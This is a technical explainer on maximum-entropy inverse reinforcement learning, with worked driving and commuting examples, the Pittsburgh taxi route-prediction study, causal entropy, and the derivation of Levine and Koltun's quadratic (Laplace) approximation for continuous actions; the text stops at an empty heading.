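# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the quadratic approximation used to infer reward weights

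## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person is trying to achieve from what the person does. It infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given that rule and searches for the behaviour with the highest score. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a probabilistic model in which a person may take any course of action, but the probability of each one grows exponentially with its reward. For continuous actions such as braking or steering, these probabilities usually take too much computation to calculate exactly, but a quadratic approximation of the reward makes them quick to calculate.

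Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces his formulation. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what the agent could sense, along with a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

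IRL is useful because people can often do a task whose scoring rule they cannot write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state the exact trade-off. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car joining a congested motorway. An engineer might give it +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each action that moves it further away. That rule omits how much room to keep behind one car and in front of the next, and the engineer would have to correct each such omission with more tuning by hand. Recorded merges by human drivers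 already reflect these preferences, and IRL tries to infer them from the recordings.

### A driver choosing how hard to accelerate

Take a driver on an empty road, moving at 20 metres per second where the limit is 25, who decides once a second how hard to accelerate. The *state* is whatever about the situation matters to the next decision, which here is just the speed, v. The *action* is the acceleration, a, in metres per second squared. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. With one-second steps the rule is

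next v = v + a

A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from a person. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

A *feature* is a measurable property of a trajectory. Two will do for this driver: f₁, the squared gap between the speed after each action and the limit, and f₂, the squared acceleration, which stands for discomfort. Both add up over the seconds of the trip. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

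R(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) = θ·f(τ)

IRL tries to recover the numbers θ, called the *reward weights*. For a driver who dislikes both slowness and discomfort, both weights are negative, and their ratio determines how much discomfort the driver will accept to reach the speed limit. The sum has to be linear only in the weights, so the features can be nonlinear, as these two are. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, the sum could represent any reward function.

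### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose the trip lasts one second and the driver accelerates at 2. With weights of −2 and −3, the reward for accelerating at a is −2(5 − a)² − 3a², which is highest at a = 2, so those weights fit the driver's behaviour. Weights of −4 and −6 also fit, as does any other pair of negative weights in the same ratio. Weights of zero fit too, because every acceleration then has a reward of zero and accelerating at 2 is as good as any other choice.

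A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data do not single out one answer.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As Arora and Doshi note, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other candidate rewards lead to the same recorded behaviour but different behaviour elsewhere. A driver who wants to travel at 22 metres per second and doesn't care about comfort would also accelerate at 2 from a speed of 20. From 17.5, the driver with weights −2 and −3 accelerates at 3, while the one aiming for 22 accelerates at 4.5. A recording from the lower speed would distinguish them, which is why Russell's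 formulation specifies behaviour "in a variety of circumstances". More variety shrinks the set of candidates but never removes the rescaled copies or the zero reward.

### Matching the average features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with the ambiguity. They wanted a learner that performs as well as the demonstrator, and for that purpose the true weights turn out to be unnecessary. Write f̄ for the average of the features over many trajectories. Because the reward is linear in the weights,

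average R(learner) − average R(driver) = θ·(f̄(learner) − f̄(driver)) = 0

whenever the two sets of averages are equal, whatever θ may be. A near match is nearly as good. If the distance between the two sets of averages is at most ε, and the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than one, then the two average rewards differ by at most ε.

Their algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The learner can then mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip and following it to the end. The number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it quadruples when the permitted gap is halved.

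In a simulated grid world with 64 features, this learner came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions directly. Abbeel and Ng also tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. They ran 30 rounds per style and picked a policy by inspection. In the polite style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learner 60.4%. The match was looser in the nasty style, where the demonstrator spent 46.7% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32.0%, though their collision rates were similar. The recovered weights mostly looked sensible, with penalties for collisions in the polite style, but there is no theoretical guarantee that they will be.

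The guarantee covers only rewards that the chosen features can express. If the driver also watches a car behind, and no feature records that car, the learner may do worse than the driver. Abbeel and Ng bound this shortfall in proportion to the size of the missing part of the reward. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) objected in *Maximum Margin Planning* that matching is a demanding requirement, because a learner that achieves it performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under every linear reward, when only one of those rewards matters.

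A further ambiguity appears when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose the same driver, always starting from 20, accelerates at 1 on half of all trips and at 3 on the other half. The average squared gap to the limit is then 10 and the average squared acceleration is 5. No single acceleration yields both numbers, so a learner has to randomise to match them, and it can do so in many ways. The table below shows three, with the probability each assigns to accelerations from 0 to 4. The last column gives the entropy, a measure of spread.

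| Distribution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average f₁ | Average f₂ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-value | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Mostly 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 10 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Spread out | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 10 | 5 | 1.41 |

All three distributions pass the feature-matching test and earn the same average reward under any weights (−35 with weights of −2 and −3). But the probability that the driver accelerates at exactly 2 is zero under the two-value distribution, three in four under "mostly 2" and three in eight under the spread-out one. Osa and colleagues note that infinitely many distributions typically share a given set of averages. Ziebart and colleagues' main objection to feature matching was that, on its own, it offers no way to choose among them. The choice hardly matters for Abbeel and Ng's purpose, since a learner that only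 has to score well can use any of the three, but it does matter for predicting what a human driver will do next.

### Maximum-margin methods and noisy drivers

Ng and Russell's own remedy for degeneracy was to prefer the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its competitors. Ratliff and colleagues developed the idea into a full planning method. It asks for weights that satisfy

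θ·f(demonstration) + ζ ≥ θ·f(τ) + loss(τ)

for every possible trajectory τ. The loss measures how far τ departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not, so very different trajectories have to lose by a wider margin. The slack ζ permits a violation at a price. The method then picks the weights with the best combination of small size and small total slack. Zero weights no longer get through for free, because they make both reward terms zero and leave the whole loss for the slack to cover. On satellite images, a single example path was enough for the planner to learn to follow roads in new terrain, and a different example taught it to keep to the trees.

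Noisy demonstrations cause trouble here. Let the driver accelerate at 1 on Monday and at 3 on Tuesday, from the same speed. Monday's demonstration requires R(1) + ζ₁ ≥ R(3) + loss, and Tuesday's requires R(3) + ζ₂ ≥ R(1) + loss. Add the two, taking the loss to be the same in both directions, and the rewards cancel:

ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≥ 2 × loss

No choice of weights can reduce that sum. The method still returns weights, but they rest on a requirement that the data contradict, and they come with no estimate of how often the driver makes each choice. According to Ziebart and colleagues, this happens quite often, either because people act imperfectly or because the planner's model omits something the person was reacting to. Osa and colleagues judge that the margin approach works well when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives. Ratliff and colleagues claimed only to imitate behaviour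 and took no position on whether a true reward existed behind it.

### Entropy, likelihood and the Gaussian integral

A probabilistic model can account for the driver who takes action 1 on Monday and action 3 on Tuesday, because it can give both actions a substantial probability. Building and fitting such a model requires some standard mathematics.

*Shannon entropy* measures how spread out a distribution p is:

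entropy(p) = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ)

with an integral in place of the sum when trajectories vary continuously. In the discrete case it is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally probable. Ziebart and colleagues resolve the ambiguity in the table by taking the distribution with the highest entropy among those that reproduce the demonstrated averages.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the demonstrations τ₁ to τₘ, taken as independent:

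likelihood(θ) = P(τ₁|θ) × P(τ₂|θ) × … × P(τₘ|θ)

In practice people maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. For Monday's 1 and Tuesday's 3, the two-value distribution has a likelihood of 1/4, the spread-out one 1/16, and the "mostly 2" distribution zero. Maximising likelihood alone therefore favours a model that puts all its probability on what has already happened. One has to choose a family of distributions first, for other reasons, and then use likelihood to set its weights.

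The *gradient*, g, is the slope of the total reward with respect to the actions:

g = ∂R/∂a

With weights of −2 and −3 it equals 20 − 10a in the one-second example. At a = 1 the slope is 10, so pressing harder would raise the reward, and at a = 2 it is zero. A longer trip has one slope for each action. (Fitting the weights also involves a gradient, that of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, but the symbol g always refers to the actions.)

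The *Hessian*, H, collects the second derivatives, which describe curvature:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²R/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ

For one action, the Hessian is a single number, here −10, and its negative sign means that the reward curves downward on both sides of its peak. For n actions, it is an n-by-n matrix whose off-diagonal entries describe how accelerating now changes the value of accelerating later. Doubling the weights to −4 and −6 leaves the peak at 2 but makes the Hessian −20. An observer who expects drivers to scatter around the peak, and to scatter less when the peak is sharper, can detect that change, whereas one who assumes a perfect driver cannot.

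The *Gaussian integral* is the area under a bell curve:

∫ exp(−½hx²) dx = √(2π/h)

A model that makes probabilities proportional to exp(reward) must divide by the total of exp(reward) over everything the driver could have done, so that the probabilities add up to one. When the reward is quadratic with a single peak, exp(reward) is a bell curve. With one variable, the area under the curve is its peak height times √(2π/h), where h is minus the second derivative of the reward. In the example h is 10, so the area is 0.79 times the peak height. With n variables, h is replaced by a matrix A, equal to minus the Hessian of the reward, and the peak height is multiplied by (2π)^(n/2)/√det(A), where det(A) is the determinant of A.

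Many distributions over human actions fit the same averages but make different predictions, so recovering a driver's weights from recorded pedal movements requires choosing which distribution to assume. It also requires a way to fit that distribution's weights when the actions are continuous. Abbeel and Ng's simulated car had five actions, and they solved a discretised version of the problem. Ten seconds of real driving at ten decisions a second contains a hundred accelerations, and even five settings for each would allow about 10⁷⁰ trajectories. With a continuous pedal, the sum over trajectories becomes an integral over a hundred dimensions, which has no closed form for most rewards.

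## Taxi routes and the maximum-entropy distribution

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for choosing a probability distribution when only a few averages are known. The rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that reproduce the averages. A less spread-out distribution would assume information beyond those averages. Jaynes was working on statistical mechanics, where the known average is the energy of a gas, and his rule led to the exponential formula physicists already used. Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to the routes people drive.

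Suppose commuters can take three routes to work, with delays of 0, 1 and 2 units, and the average delay over many trips is 0.5. If a share t takes the slowest route, a share 0.5 + t must take the fastest and 0.5 − 2t the middle one. Any t from 0 to 0.25 is consistent with this average. The table shows both extremes and the split with the highest entropy.

| Split | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Average delay | Entropy |
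|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the slowest route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Nobody on the middle route | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.901 |

The first two rows each rule out a route, and an average delay of 0.5 gives no reason to rule out either. Counting the possible orders of trips leads to the same preference. A hundred trips with a total delay of 50 can split 50–50–0 in about 10²⁹ orders, and 62–26–12 in about 150 million times as many. Someone who knows only the total and considers every order equally likely should expect a split close to the second.

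That argument treats the three routes as equally likely before any data arrive, so the answer depends on how one lists them. If the map shows the fastest road as two routes, both with zero delay, the maximum-entropy split changes to 64% for that road, shared between its two copies, and 21% and 14% for the other two.

### The multipliers are the reward weights

For trajectories in general, the problem is to maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄, where f̄ is the average of the features over the demonstrations, and Σ p(τ) = 1. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets a price on departing from a constraint. With multipliers θ for the features and μ for the total, the quantity to maximise becomes

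−Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + θ·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + μ(Σ p(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

This gives p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) × exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every trajectory, and the probabilities have to add up to one, so it must equal 1/Z:

P(τ|θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so the maximum is unique. The exponential also keeps every probability positive without a further constraint. Z is called the *partition function*, a term from statistical mechanics.

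The multipliers have the same role as the weights θ in the reward R(τ) = θ·f(τ). The derivation does not assume that commuters maximise anything. The weights are the values that make the distribution match the observed averages, and interpreting them as preferences is a further step. Under this distribution, two trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

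For the three routes, write the reward as −θ × delay, so that a positive θ means a dislike of delay, and let x = exp(−θ). The average delay is 0.5 when

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 0.5

which simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 0.434, so θ ≈ 0.834 and Z ≈ 1.623. Dividing 1, x and x² by Z gives the probabilities in the last row of the table.

This removes two ambiguities in earlier methods. Zero weights no longer fit, because θ = 0 spreads the commuters evenly and makes the average delay 1. Rescaled weights don't fit either, because doubling θ puts 82% of commuters on the fastest route and cuts the average delay to 0.21. If every recorded trip had taken the fastest route, however, no finite θ would match the average of zero, and θ would grow without limit during fitting. The weight also depends on the list of routes, so listing the fastest road twice lowers θ from 0.834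 to 0.405.

### Fitting the weights by likelihood

Three routes and one feature lead to a quadratic equation, but a road map does not. The practical method comes from substituting the exponential form back into the Lagrangian, which leaves a function of the weights alone:

ln Z(θ) − θ·f̄

Minimising this function is the *dual* of the entropy problem, and the function's lowest value equals the highest attainable entropy. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under P(τ|θ) is θ·f̄ − ln Z(θ), which is the negative of this function. The weights that solve the entropy problem therefore also make the demonstrations most probable. In the commuting example, the highest average log-likelihood is −0.901, the negative of the entropy in the table.

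The slope of the average log-likelihood is

f̄ − Σ P(τ|θ) f(τ)

or observed features minus expected features. One can climb this slope from any starting point. With minus the delay as the feature, θ = 0 gives an expected delay of 1 against an observed 0.5, so the slope is 0.5. Adding the slope to θ at each round gives 0.5, 0.68, 0.76, 0.80 and so on towards 0.834. The curvature is minus the variance of the feature under the model, which can never be positive, so the log-likelihood is concave and the climb cannot get stuck on a lower peak. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex, which is true of its negative.) At the top, the slope is zero and the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's performance applies.

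Real averages come from a limited number of trips, so matching them exactly would fit some of the noise. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that if the model only has to match each average to within some tolerance, the dual gains a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each weight. If the average delay can lie within 0.1 of the observed 0.5, the entropy is highest at an average of 0.6, which lowers θ from 0.834 to 0.64.

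One could skip the weights and record how often people took each route, but that works only for the routes on record. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. If the robot has only learned to turn right at a certain junction, it has no guidance at junctions where the expert never drove, but if it has learned that the expert prefers higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan on unfamiliar streets. Similarly, the share of commuters on each of the three old routes doesn't show how commuters would divide between two new roads with delays of 1 and 3. The weight of 0.834 predicts that 84% will take the quicker one.

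The entropy in this method measures how widely probability is spread over trajectories, though descriptions often blur this. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the method a way to find the most non-committal reward function consistent with the demonstrations, and Gammelli and colleagues use nearly the same words. Taken literally, that wording suggests a spread over reward functions, but the fit gives a single set of weights and does not measure how confident one should be in them.

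Bayesian IRL starts from prior beliefs about the weights and updates them on the demonstrations, which produces a distribution over reward functions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead models the reward for a given action in a given state as random.

### Summing over every route on a map

Each step up the slope needs Z and the expected features, and both are sums over all possible routes. A street grid of 20 by 20 junctions has about 35 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, before counting any detours. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working junction by junction. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from junction s to the destination. Every such route begins with one of the roads out of s, so

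Z(s) = Σ exp(reward of the road) × Z(junction at its end)

with one term for each road and Z = 1 at the destination. On the 20-by-20 grid this means 400 junctions instead of 35 billion routes.

Suppose the fastest of the three commuting routes leaves home on its own road, while the other two share a first road with no delay and divide at a junction M. The backward pass starts from the destination and gives Z = 0.434 + 0.189 = 0.623 at M, then Z = 1 + 0.623 = 1.623 at home, the same total as before. The probability of taking a road is its term in Z divided by the Z of the junction where it starts. A commuter therefore heads for M with probability 0.623/1.623 = 0.384 and then takes the quicker branch with probability 0.434/0.623 = 0.697.

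A forward pass then starts from home and multiplies these probabilities along the way, which gives the expected number of visits to every road. The quicker branch gets 0.384 × 0.697 = 0.268, as in the table. The expected features are the sum of each road's expected visits times its features, and the slope is the observed features minus the expected ones.

Loops can make the sum over routes infinite even when every road has a negative reward. If two loops lead back to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5, then every extra lap multiplies the total by 2 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.2, and the sum grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues note that this cannot happen at the best-fitting weights when all the demonstrations end in finitely many steps. Their procedure also cuts the sum off at a large fixed number of steps.

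When each action has one certain outcome, the computation for both passes is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the length of the trip. If an action can lead to any state, the computation grows with the square of the number of states, according to Snoswell and colleagues. Either is manageable for a map, where each state is a road segment, but not when the state has several continuous parts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the standard calculation, in which a grid with N points along each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states. A car's position, speed and heading take up four dimensions, so a hundred points along each make 10⁸ states, and adding a second car makes 10¹⁶.

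The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that no algorithm avoids it in the worst case for continuous planning problems in general, although problems with special structure may be easier. IRL requires solving the planning problem again at every update of the weights, whereas ordinary planning requires solving it only once.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

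Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. Because the GPS points were sparse, the researchers used a statistical filter to match them to roads. They then split the traces wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough, which produced about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short (under ten road segments), too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips (about 1,850) and tested on the other 7,403.

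The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which served as states, and more than 900,000 transitions between them, which served as actions. Each trip had its own destination, where reward stopped accumulating, but all trips shared one set of reward weights. The 22 features measured the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. To save time, the researchers summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes.

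These features leave some of the weights undetermined. Every mile counts once by road type and once by speed band, so adding a constant to all the road-type weights and subtracting it from all the speed weights changes neither the reward of any route nor the predictions. A single weight therefore doesn't measure the penalty for driving on, say, a local road.

The researchers compared the maximum-entropy model with three others. The first predicted the fastest route, weighting each mile in inverse proportion to the road's speed. The second was maximum-margin planning. The third, the action-based model, chose each turn with a probability that grew exponentially with the reward of the best route after that turn. The researchers scored it twice, once on its most probable route and once on the route with the highest total reward under its learned weights. They gave every model the start and end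 of each test trip.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model scored best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that all the differences are significant at the 1% level. Its lead in predicting the route itself is small. Its routes shared 6.4 percentage points more distance with the real routes than the fastest-route rule's did, but the action-based model, which also learned costs, had a 5.4-point advantage over the same rule, so most of the improvement came from learning costs at all. The gap in log probability is more impressive.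 If the logarithms are natural, a typical real route was 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model as under the action-based model.

The two models assign probabilities differently where roads fork. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model compares only the best continuation of each first turn, so it gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the others. On the way back from B to A, the roads fork in different places, so the action-based probabilities change even though the routes are the same. Under the action-based model, the best route also need not be the most probable. Its likelihood is not concave in the weights, so a search for the best weights can stop at a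 poor solution.

Because the model gives probabilities, it can also guess where a driver is going. Suppose a taxi has driven from A to B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible destination is proportional to

(Z from B to the destination) / (Z from A to the destination) × prior probability of the destination

The ratio is small for any destination the taxi has not moved closer to, so eastern destinations soon become improbable when the taxi heads west.

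*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reported results for a version that also used the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. Its predictions shared 82.6% of the distance with the real routes, and 61.0% of trips passed the 90% test. Models that learned the next turn at each junction directly, given the destination, scored about 62% and 30%, below the fastest-route rule's 72.5% and 44.0%. This is good evidence that weights transfer to unfamiliar trips better than copied turns do.

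Snoswell and colleagues later tested the model on taxis in Porto. From 1.7 million GPS traces of 442 taxis, they kept 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. They fitted 14 features on 70% of the trips and tested on the rest. Their own exact algorithm for the maximum-entropy model predicted routes better than a rule that always took the shortest one. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule, and so did a model with random weights. The Pittsburgh study had limited its sum to reasonably good routes, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The Pittsburgh scores apply to that restricted procedure, not to every implementation of the formula.

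Route choice has remained the showcase for IRL. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its measure of global route quality by 16–24%. As far as they know, it is the largest published real-world application of IRL.

### Uncertain outcomes and causal entropy

On a road map, turning left always leads to the same street. Elsewhere an action can have several outcomes, and the 2008 formula is then only an approximation. Ziebart and colleagues began from an exact idea. Imagine that chance settles in advance what every possible action would lead to. Given those outcomes the world is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, and one can average over all the ways chance might fall. That average is usually too hard to compute. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on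 behaviour and that Z is the same however chance falls, which leads to

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z × (probability of each outcome along τ, given the action)

This formula can give badly wrong predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose a commuter chooses between a road that always causes a delay of 1 and a bridge that is clear half the time and causes a delay of 10 the other half, for an average of 5. With θ = 0.834, the road contributes exp(−0.834) = 0.434 to the sum. The bridge contributes 0.500, almost all of it from the clear days. The formula therefore predicts that 54% of commuters take the bridge and that they find it clear more than 99.9% of the time. This happens because the exponential reweights the outcomes as well as the choices, as if commuters had some control over whether the bridge is clear.

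Ziebart's remedy, which he developed in his 2010 doctoral thesis and a paper with Bagnell and Dey the same year, was to measure the entropy of the person's choices alone. *Causal entropy* is the average of

−Σ ln π(action at time t | states up to time t)

where π is the policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains the word "causal" as ruling out any use of future information: each choice can depend on what has already happened and on nothing later. One maximises this entropy subject to matched features, as before, while the outcomes keep their true probabilities. The solution is again a backward recursion:

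Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. The 2008 formula has the same structure, except that it replaces the average of V(s′) with ln Σ P(s′|s, a) exp V(s′), which favours the best outcomes. Without randomness, the two are equal and V is ln Z, so the choice of formula doesn't affect the Pittsburgh model. It makes a large difference at the bridge, where averaging gives a Q of −0.834 × 5 = −4.17 for the bridge and −0.834 for the road, so 3.4% of commuters take the bridge.

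Ziebart and colleagues had already moved towards this in their follow-up on human behaviour, where they put the average over outcomes inside the exponent. The recursion printed there has Z(s′) where it needs ln Z(s′) to agree with the deterministic case.

Snoswell and colleagues defend the 2008 formula on other grounds. They keep the same constraint on the features but minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the trajectory distribution and the one that the dynamics alone would produce. The Lagrange steps then give the 2008 formula exactly, without assuming that randomness has little effect. However, their minimisation includes distributions that no driver could bring about because they require a bridge to be clear more often than it is. Allowing these distributions is usually wrong for modelling human choices. If one allows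 only distributions that some policy can produce, the divergence equals minus the causal entropy and the solution is Ziebart's later model.

They also found a fault in the 2008 algorithm. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithm computes equal visits to all states whatever the reward, which is correct for such a world. But the 2008 formula still gives more weight to rewarding states, so the slope the algorithm computes is not the slope of the likelihood it is meant to maximise.

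Snoswell and colleagues tested how much this matters by running both algorithms on a simulated frozen lake, a standard test problem with 16 cells on which the player often slips. From 50 demonstrations, the policy based on their exact algorithm's reward fell short of the best policy by 55 points on average, against 634 for the 2008 algorithm. They did not include causal entropy in this comparison. Even an optimal player fails in about 18% of games, and these failures kept the exact algorithm's error from shrinking to zero with more demonstrations. The error did shrink to zero when they removed the failed games from the data. This suggests that, under the formula, bad luck had counted as evidence of what the player wanted.

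### Where the randomness comes from

In Jaynes's argument, the spread of the distribution represents what the observer does not know. Recent work often treats it as part of what the person wants. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), for example, assumes that a person maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their own policy, and the exponential formula then follows without any matching of features. In a third account, which comes from economics and is surveyed by Rawat and Rust, people always pick the best available action, but their choices look random because they respond to things the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are the same as those under maximum causal entropy.

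We cannot tell from choices alone which account is right. Under the second account, probabilities depend only on the reward divided by λ, so a commuter with a weight of 0.834 and λ = 1 behaves like one who minds delay twice as much and has λ = 2. Many authors write 1/λ as a multiplier β on the reward and call it the *rationality coefficient*, because people with a high β choose high-reward options more reliably. Under the economists' account, the same number reflects how strong the hidden influences are. A fitted weight therefore measures preference relative to the amount of noise, so two groups of drivers with the same preferences can have different weights.

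Other recent papers adapt Ziebart's constrained problem. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) models large crowds in which each person responds to the overall distribution of the others. It searches for the reward in a broad space of functions, so the researcher does not have to choose a short list of features. The 2026 paper on average reward also models crowds, but it maximises causal entropy per time step over the long run. Its dual problem is again convex and contains ln Z.

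The Pittsburgh model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) instead assume that demonstrators belong to several types, each with its own weights and its own Z, and that certain states are off limits to everyone. Because the demonstrations are not labelled by type, the method alternates between estimating which type produced each one and refitting the weights. On a small grid with 20 demonstrations from two types, it correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles because neither type had happened to cross them.

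## One driver's acceleration and the closed-form quadratic approximation

With a continuous pedal, the partition function Z is an integral over every acceleration the driver could have chosen at every step. *Diversity in Action* (2020), a paper on inferring the rewards of several agents at once, lists ways researchers have handled this integral. Some replace the distribution with spikes at the observed trajectories, some estimate it from random samples, and some re-solve the full reinforcement learning problem at each weight update. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replaced the reward near the observed actions with a quadratic, which turns Z into a Gaussian integral with a known formula. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation.

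### Deriving the formula

Let a be the list of d accelerations in a demonstration, and a′ any other list the driver could have chosen from the same starting state. Each action has one certain outcome, so the actions determine the whole trajectory and its total reward R(a). The exact probability density of the demonstration is

P(a) = exp(R(a)) / ∫ exp(R(a′)) da′

Write x = a′ − a for the difference between the two lists, and expand the reward to second order around the demonstration:

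R(a′) ≈ R(a) + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the recorded actions. The term gᵀx adds up each slope times the matching change, and xᵀHx does the same for the curvatures. Put this into the integral, and exp(R(a)) appears above and below the line and cancels:

P(a) ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(gᵀx + ½xᵀHx) dx

Completing the square separates the part that depends on x from the part that does not:

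gᵀx + ½xᵀHx = ½(x + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(x + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g

The last term is a constant and comes out of the integral. If the reward curves downward in every direction, what remains is a bell curve centred on x = −H⁻¹g, and its area is (2π)^(d/2)/√|−H|, where |−H| is the determinant of −H. Taking logarithms gives the closed form:

ln P(a) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π

Levine and Koltun's final formula has |H| where it should have |−H|, although the previous line of their derivation has the correct sign. The two determinants are equal when the number of actions is even, so the error can go unnoticed, but when the number is odd, |H| is negative at a peak and has no real logarithm. Park and Levine give the correct version in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, which applies the method to motion-captured running.

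As an example, return to the driver at 20 metres per second with a limit of 25 and weights of −2 and −3, and let the trip last two seconds:

R(a₁, a₂) = −2[(5 − a₁)² + (5 − a₁ − a₂)²] − 3(a₁² + a₂²)

Suppose the driver accelerates at 2 and then at 1. The reward's slopes are 8 and 2, and its curvatures are −14 for the first action and −10 for the second. The off-diagonal entries of H are −4 because accelerating now makes accelerating later less valuable. The determinant of −H is 14 × 10 − 4² = 124, and ½gᵀH⁻¹g is about −2.29. The log density is therefore −2.29 + 2.41 − 1.84 = −1.72. This calculation needs no integration, and the approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

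For the ten-second trip with a hundred accelerations, the main task is to solve a hundred linear equations for H⁻¹g. The work grows with the cube of the number of actions, so it takes roughly a million operations, where even a coarse enumeration had 10⁷⁰ trajectories to visit. (Levine and Koltun also give a faster version for long sequences.)

### Gradient and curvature

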